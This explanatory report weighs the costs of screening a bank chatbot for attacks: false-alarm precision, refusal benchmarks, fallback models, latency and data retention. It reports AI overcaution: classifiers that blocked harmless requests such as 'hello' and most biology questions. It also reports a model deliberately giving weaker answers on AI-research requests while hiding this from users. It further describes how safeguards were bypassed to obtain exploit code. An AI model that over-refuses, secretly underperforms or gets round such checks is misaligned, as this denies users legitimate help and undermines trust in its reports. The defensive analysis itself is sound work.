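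Once code controls the layers, it can also set their order. If every layer reads the same text and can only block it, the order doesn't affect which messages get through, so the bank should start with the check that uses the least compute and skip the rest whenever a check blocks the message. The order matters when a layer changes the text. The bank should remove invisible characters before it compares a message with a list of known attacks. It should add any self-reminder after the harm screen has finished, or the screen will check the bank's words along with the customer's.

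Faults in this surrounding code can make good classifiers ineffective. Cunningham and colleagues report that software bugs sometimes worked as effective jailbreaks during development, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. For the bank, this means sending test attacks through the website and app its customers use, because an app that sends messages to the main model by a different route might never call the screen.

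## What do these defences cost legitimate users and the operator?

Nearly all the messages the bank receives come from honest customers, so even a screen that rarely makes mistakes can block more honest messages than attacks. Screening also adds cost to every message and sometimes delays it, and some safeguards require storing customers' messages.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bank's chatbot grows to 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are hostile. The harm screen catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate messages. It stops 90 attacks and blocks 1,998 honest messages, so only about 4% of its alarms are right. In general, this share, the screen's precision, is

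precision = (a × c) / (a × c + (1 − a) × f)

where a is the share of messages that are attacks, c is the share of attacks caught and f is the false alarm rate.

| Screen | Attacks stopped | Legitimate messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.05% | 90 | 50 | 64% |

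Catching every attack would hardly improve precision. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% raises it to 64%.

Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their own best detector. Its precision was 89% when one message in ten was an attack, but 7% at the bank's rate in this example of one in 1,000.

If the bank blocks messages based on the first screen alone, it turns away 22 legitimate messages for each attack it stops. That might be worthwhile if each attack could empty an account, but not if most attackers want an investment tip that the main model would probably refuse to give anyway.

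Sending flagged messages to a second check works better, because the second check handles only 2,088 messages, about 2% of the traffic. If it had the same error rates as the first and failed independently, the two together would stop 81 attacks and block 40 legitimate messages. The real result would probably be worse, since a legitimate message that one screen wrongly flags is more likely than average to be flagged by another. Staff would need over 17 hours a day to read the flagged messages at half a minute each.

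Banning users after a single flag would be indefensible with the first screen, because about 96% of the messages it flags are legitimate. Even with the better screen, more than a third of the flagged messages are legitimate.

The bank won't know its exact attack rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers impersonation fraud, recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of rates. If 500 of the 100,000 messages were attacks, the first screen's precision would be 18%. The paper also suggests limiting checks to high-stakes decisions, where attacks should be more common, and notes that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm leads to a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. The bank could apply its strictest check only when a customer asks the chatbot to do something, such as freeze a card.

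Precision also depends on what honest users write. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harmless ones chosen to be difficult. The precision of the bank's screen could therefore drop suddenly if a new scam prompted thousands of customers to write in about fraud.

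### How researchers measure false refusals

Researchers often use XSTest, the collection of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on which Bayoumi and colleagues measured false refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses the guard model WildGuard to decide which replies are refusals. If WildGuard's output lacks the expected wording, the software counts the reply as an answer, which can make the measured false-refusal rate too low.

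OR-Bench is another collection made to provoke needless refusals. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic expect much higher false positive rates on it than in ordinary use, because it contains so many borderline and harmful-seeming prompts. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the choice of test. When Alotaibi and Ahmed added a prompt that encouraged refusals, their model refused 39% of harmless prompts written to match harmful ones, and 86% of a sample from OR-Bench.

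False-positive rates are usually lower on real traffic. The family of guard models in *PGuard* (2026) wrongly flagged about 6% to 15% of harmless queries on the XSTest and OR-Bench benchmarks, depending on the version, and 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real use. At 4%, the bank would still block about 4,000 honest messages a day.

XSTest can also understate how often a defence refuses harmless questions. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six open models, using both XSTest and harmless questions from real users. With a perplexity filter, the models fully refused 12% to 20% of the XSTest prompts but 43% to 45% of the real questions. This may be because real users write less predictable text than researchers do. The paper still recommends such filters for general assistants because they take little compute and barely affect scores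 on standard tests of ability, but an operator would probably object to refusing over 40% of harmless questions from real users.

A model that scores well on XSTest may not score well even on another test of the same kind. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found no significant correlation between models' results on XSTest and on its newly generated borderline questions. It also found that models that refused more harmful prompts refused more harmless ones too. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions.

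The most useful test for the bank is a random sample of its own messages, labelled by staff and including ones the screen allowed. The bank would need thousands of legitimate messages to tell a false alarm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, because 1,000 would produce on average half a false alarm at the lower rate and one at the higher rate.

### Who gets refused by mistake

False positives can fall mostly on a small group of users, which an average rate doesn't show. Shire and Kim ran their best detector on harmless security-related prompts from public collections. It flagged 59% of the prompts phrased as instructions, such as requests to play a role or run a script, and 25% of the rest. Someone who works in security and writes detailed instructions could therefore be flagged constantly, even if most customers never notice the filter.

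Answers to health questions may suffer in a similar way. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added Llama Guard to Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on multiple-choice health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions, while its score on school mathematics stayed the same. These figures may be unreliable, because several different defences produced almost the same low scores. The scoring software may have been unable to read the defended models' answers. But Anthropic's own safeguards have blocked medical questions, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 showed.

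There is less evidence about people who write in less common languages. A perplexity filter seems likely to wrongly block their messages more often, because a model trained mostly on English will predict many other languages poorly. The bank should measure both false refusals and missed attacks separately for each language its customers use.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers set to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Mythos 5, released the same day to a small group of partners, uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic has far more resources than the bank, but it faced the same choice of threshold and has explained its choice in some detail.

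Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block a "safety margin". A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin reduces the number of harmful requests the classifiers miss and gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so the attacker reaches something in the margin rather than the dangerous abilities beyond it. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

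At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. They blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic later said that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Anthropic says the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions instead of messages and includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it isn't a false refusal rate. It also averages over people who do very different work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

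Users found many examples that were hard to defend:

- The question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.
- One customer reported a flag in a session where the only user input was "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026).
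- Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable wouldn't even read a blog post, in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes asking it to rewrite a genomics program in the programming language Rust. It flagged the request immediately.

Anthropic later said that its cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to block translating code into more secure languages. Patro's programming task may have triggered the biology classifier instead. AIChief reports that Matt Suiche, another security specialist, told TechCrunch that requests for secure code also caused a switch to a weaker model. He suspected that the filter reacted to vocabulary, but called the problem understandable at such an early stage.

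A separate restriction caused more anger because Anthropic had hidden it from users. When Fable 5 detected requests about frontier AI development, it deliberately gave weaker answers. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers accused the company of secret sabotage. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

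Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if researchers in the US could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

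Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. It said the technique had reached only routine defensive work inside the margin. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

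Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how many more. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many programmers Anthropic inconvenienced to stop one technique that it considered to pose little danger. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

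In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model in its tests. Users could get help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and health professionals could use Fable for more clinical tasks. The classifiers still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) notes that before the change, some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

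Besides moving the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define permitted biology, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier on new examples. A better classifier can reduce both wrongly blocked requests and missed dangerous ones, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests, but it published no miss rate for either version, so the new one may be somewhat less secure.

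Suspicion persisted after the hidden restriction ended. In November, developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models sabotaged machine learning research at every stage. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades such answers when it serves them, but said it had limited some AI research skills when training Fable 5.2. Users can't easily tell whether a model lacks a skill or is withholding it. The bank's chatbot should therefore tell customers plainly when it has declined something, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a poor answer.

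### Sending a request to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, Anthropic's apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. By August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5. Honest users still get an answer after a false alarm, so false alarms do much less harm than they would with outright refusals, and Anthropic could use a larger safety margin.

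Developers who use the API have to enable this fallback themselves, or their users get a refusal. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93% accuracy with the fallback and 56% when it counted each refusal as a failure. Its overall index fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects.

The fallback also lowers quality. In another test, which uses long practical tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the weaker model may not account for the whole gap.

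The bank can't copy this directly. Anthropic's fallback is safe because Opus lacks the abilities that make Fable dangerous. A small model can recommend an investment fund as easily as a large one, so switching models wouldn't help the bank enforce that rule. The bank needs a fallback that removes whatever creates the risk. It could answer a flagged message with the card-freezing tool switched off, show an approved help page or pass the customer to a member of staff.

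### The price of an extra call

Almost all of a harm screen's cost comes from the tokens it reads, because its verdict is only a few tokens long. Suppose the screen costs a tenth as much per token as the main model, which reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and conversation for each reply. If the screen reads only the latest message and its own short prompt, totalling 200 tokens, it adds 1% to the operator's input cost. If it also reads 2,000 tokens, it adds 10%. Letting the screen reason before it gives a verdict adds more, because the operator also pays for the reasoning it generates.

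Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimated that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost of running the model. They tested two ways to reduce this added cost by reusing calculations the main model had already made. One retrains only the main model's last layer to classify messages. The other uses a linear probe, a simple formula of the kind Anthropic later built into its cascade.

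The classifiers were trained on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and their catch rates were compared at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would have increased computation by about 25%. The best probes did about as well as a classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the main model, and they required almost no extra computation.

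How a probe combines its scores matters in long messages. A probe that averaged over all the tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because harmless text drowned out a short dangerous passage. A better version keeps a running score,

new score = 0.5 × score of the current token + 0.5 × previous running score

and judges the message by the highest value the running score reaches, so a few alarming words can still trigger it.

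The researchers also tested two-stage cascades. The cost is

total cost = cost of the first stage + (share of harmless messages passed on × cost of the second stage)

If the first stage costs 2% as much to run as the main model and passes a tenth of messages to a second stage that costs 25% as much, screening adds 4.5% to the main model's cost. Running the second stage on every message would add 25%. In the experiment, the best first stages cut the cost of using the strongest classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Some combinations did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage did not pass on some messages that the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

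Nobody in that study attacked these classifiers directly, but Anthropic has since adopted the approach. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Opus 5 runs a probe on every request and passes on only what the probe flags.

Other defences can add far more delay and energy use than a screen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that SmoothLLM, which sends several altered copies of a message to the main model, increased both by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B. A perplexity filter added very little to either.

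### Screening before or alongside the main model

If the bank waits for the screen's verdict before calling the main model, every customer waits for both. For example, if the screen takes 0.4 seconds and the main model takes 0.9 seconds to produce its first word, the customer waits 1.3 seconds. Starting both at once and holding back the reply until the verdict arrives cuts the wait to 0.9 seconds. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that small classifiers running in parallel needn't delay the first word. A second stage adds delay only for the few messages that reach it.

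Running the screen and the main model at the same time means paying for main-model replies that nobody will see, on about 2% of messages with the first screen in the bank's example. The main model also processes hostile messages before the screen has classified them, so the bank's code must hold back any action, such as freezing a card, until the screen has finished. An operator whose main model can act on its own should probably run the screen first and accept the extra 0.4 seconds.

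The delay from checking responses is harder to hide from the customer. A separate classifier can only check text the main model has already written, so the reply always arrives slightly late. If the classifier needs the complete answer, the customer sees nothing until the main model has finished.

### Keeping customers' messages

Screening can also mean more companies hold customers' data, and for longer. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It says it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It promises not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

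Some users found these terms unacceptable. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of its private questions. A bank's material is more sensitive than test questions, because customers' messages contain account details, debts and sometimes descriptions of crimes. The bank therefore has to check the provider's retention terms before choosing a main model, as well as the terms of any outside company that supplies the screen.
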